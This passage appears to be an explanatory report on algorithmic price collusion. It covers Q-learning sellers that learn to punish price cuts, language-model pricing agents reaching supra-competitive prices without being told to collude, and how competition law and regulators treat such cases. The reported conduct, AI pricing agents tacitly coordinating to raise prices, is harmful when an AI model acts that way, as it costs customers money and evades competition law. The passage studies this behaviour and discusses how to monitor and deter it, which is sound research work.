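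q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy neither product. The formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the one-shot equilibrium | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.92, the best joint price | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

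As in the prisoner's dilemma, both sellers do better at the high price, but each gains in the short run by undercutting the other.

Each seller ran its own Q-learning algorithm, with 15 possible prices and a memory of both sellers' last prices. That gives 225 situations and 3,375 value estimates per seller. The sellers learned only from their own profits, exchanged no messages and knew nothing about demand. Since they could see each other's prices, this is decentralised training at the visible-actions grade. They chose prices at random at first and gradually experimented less.

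Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at the highest joint profits. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the sellers might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. To test this, the researchers forced one seller in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Even when the first seller cut only to 1.74, both sellers charged about 1.55 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted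 profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

The overshoot is strong evidence of punishment, because a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not fall further first. Two controls support this reading. When the sellers gave little weight to the future (a discount factor of 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when they couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a cut. The coarse set of available prices could by itself account for a gain of up to about 12%.

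### How much depends on the algorithm

The main objection is that these results depend on how the sellers explore, update their estimates and train. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it just charged. If a low price did badly while the rival was experimenting, its estimate may stay too low after exploration fades, because the seller no longer tries that price. Calvano and colleagues note that in an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, sellers without memory restricted output even more than sellers that could punish, which suggests a failure to learn.

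They checked for undetected opportunities to undercut by calculating each seller's best response to its rival's final policy. In about half of the runs, both sellers were playing a best response along the path of play, and on average a seller gave up only 0.2% of its profits. The policies were less reliable in situations that seldom arose. So in this experiment, undetected opportunities to undercut explain little of the high prices.

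The point about sensitivity is harder to dismiss. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, cite Asker and colleagues, Abada and Lambin, and others as showing that small differences in implementation, such as the exploration rule, can change the outcome. Even in the tests by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain fell below 60% when another seller entered and left at random, and many price cuts became profitable. The gain stayed above 70% with different starting estimates and was 70% with a finer grid of 100 prices.

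Training time is another problem. In one typical setting, sellers needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm can train in a simulator before it sells anything. But a strategy learned with one partner doesn't transfer well to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different training runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time. Firms that train privately would therefore probably not collude from the first day, but they could learn to in live trading.

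### Pricing with language models

Calvano and colleagues suggested that neural networks could learn faster than Q-learning, because one observation can improve the estimates for many similar prices, but left this to future work. Large language models are neural networks already trained on a lot of text, so they need no training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let two of them set prices in the same kind of market. They told each model in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-term profit, and showed it all past prices and its own sales. They didn't mention collusion or tell the model that its competitor was a computer.

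The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. An updated version of the study, from August 2026, found the same with GPT-5.2. Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Instructions that repeated the aim of long-term profit led to profits close to the best joint level, while instructions that mentioned selling more by lowering prices led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. To test one possible cause, the researchers rewound a simulation and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set much higher prices. The models also responded to low prices by setting low prices themselves for several periods, much as the Q-learners did.

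Keppo and colleagues tested how easily this breaks down when the sellers differ. They instructed agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, to care about the distant future ("patient") or mainly about the present ("myopic").

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Patient agent and myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
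| Patient agent and Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient agent and Q-learner with a frozen policy | 2% |
| Larger and smaller versions of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data and type of algorithm all weakened collusion, but a difference in model size had little effect because the smaller model followed the larger one. The Q-learning results come from runs of only 1,000 periods, so they don't show how Q-learners behave over the much longer runs they normally need.

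Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high despite some differences between the firms' algorithms, so mixing algorithms isn't a dependable safeguard. Two firms that use the same commercial model also aren't fully separate learners. Even if they never exchange data, the same developer trained both of their pricing agents, which may help them coordinate.

Evidence from real markets is limited because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. This result fits the simulations but doesn't show that the software had learned to punish price cuts.

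### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law in the United States mainly targets agreements. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said in a speech that cases about pricing software depend on whether the competitors agreed with one another (*Old Crime, New Code*). Competitors can form such an agreement through a shared supplier if each knows that its confidential data will help set the others' prices. Glad raised the possibility that a language model trained on its users' data could serve as the shared supplier.

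The government's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, therefore restricts the flow of data. RealPage may use only rental data that is at least a year old, may not report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit over the pricing software used by Atlantic City hotels. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the court found the claims sufficient because the hotels allegedly gave current private data to a common platform, knew that their competitors did too, and nearly always followed its recommendations. A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

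The sellers in the Q-learning experiment did none of these things. Each learned from its own profits and from prices that anyone could see. Training sellers separately would therefore remove much of the evidence that American prosecutors look for, but it would not necessarily lower prices.

European law has a route that doesn't require an agreement. In guidelines adopted in September 2026, the European Commission (2026) states that several firms can hold a dominant position together through tacit coordination. It considers four factors, each of which has a counterpart in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues:

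- **Whether the firms can reach common terms.** The sellers settled on a stable price or a short cycle of prices.
- **Whether they can monitor one another.** Each seller saw the other's last price.
- **Whether they can deter cheating.** A price cut set off a price war that made it unprofitable.
- **Whether outsiders could disrupt the arrangement.** The market had a fixed set of sellers, and random entry weakened the collusion.

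The Commission acknowledges that it has rarely acted against tacit coordination on this basis, but expects that algorithms may lead to more such findings. Dominance is illegal only if the firms abuse it, and the guidelines mainly concern abuses that shut out competitors, not high prices alone. *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse*, from Finland's competition authority KKV, adds that the guidelines bind only the Commission, though they may guide national courts and authorities.

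### Rules, monitoring and limited sharing

In both tit-for-tat and the sellers' price wars, a player reacts to the other's last move. Hiding past moves would weaken collusion, as the 7% result for unequal data suggests, but it would also stop players in a prisoner's dilemma from rewarding cooperation. Learning rules can't be used to determine which kind of cooperation is desirable, because the customers have no reward in the sellers' game, so someone else has to make that decision and enforce it.

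To increase cooperation, the parties can adopt a common rule, as drivers do at junctions, or share enough about their rewards for a method such as LOLA to work. To reduce it, a platform can change the sellers' incentives. Keppo and colleagues mention proposals to base sellers' prominence on their prices, but these were designed for Q-learners, and language models may respond differently. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes public rules, written as a graph, to govern language-model agents in a simulated market. A firm can also instruct its agent to avoid collusion, and Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affect behaviour. But experiments by Fish and colleagues suggest that checking the instructions alone would miss a lot, because harmless-looking wording can raise prices.

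Monitoring has to cover the sellers together, because a pricing agent may compete with one rival and collude with another. A developer who simulates the whole market can test the agents together before release. Two competing firms could do so only by exchanging their algorithms, which could make coordination easier. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities and courts demand the algorithms from suspected firms and test them in a simulation of their industry, a test that was not possible with human price-setters.
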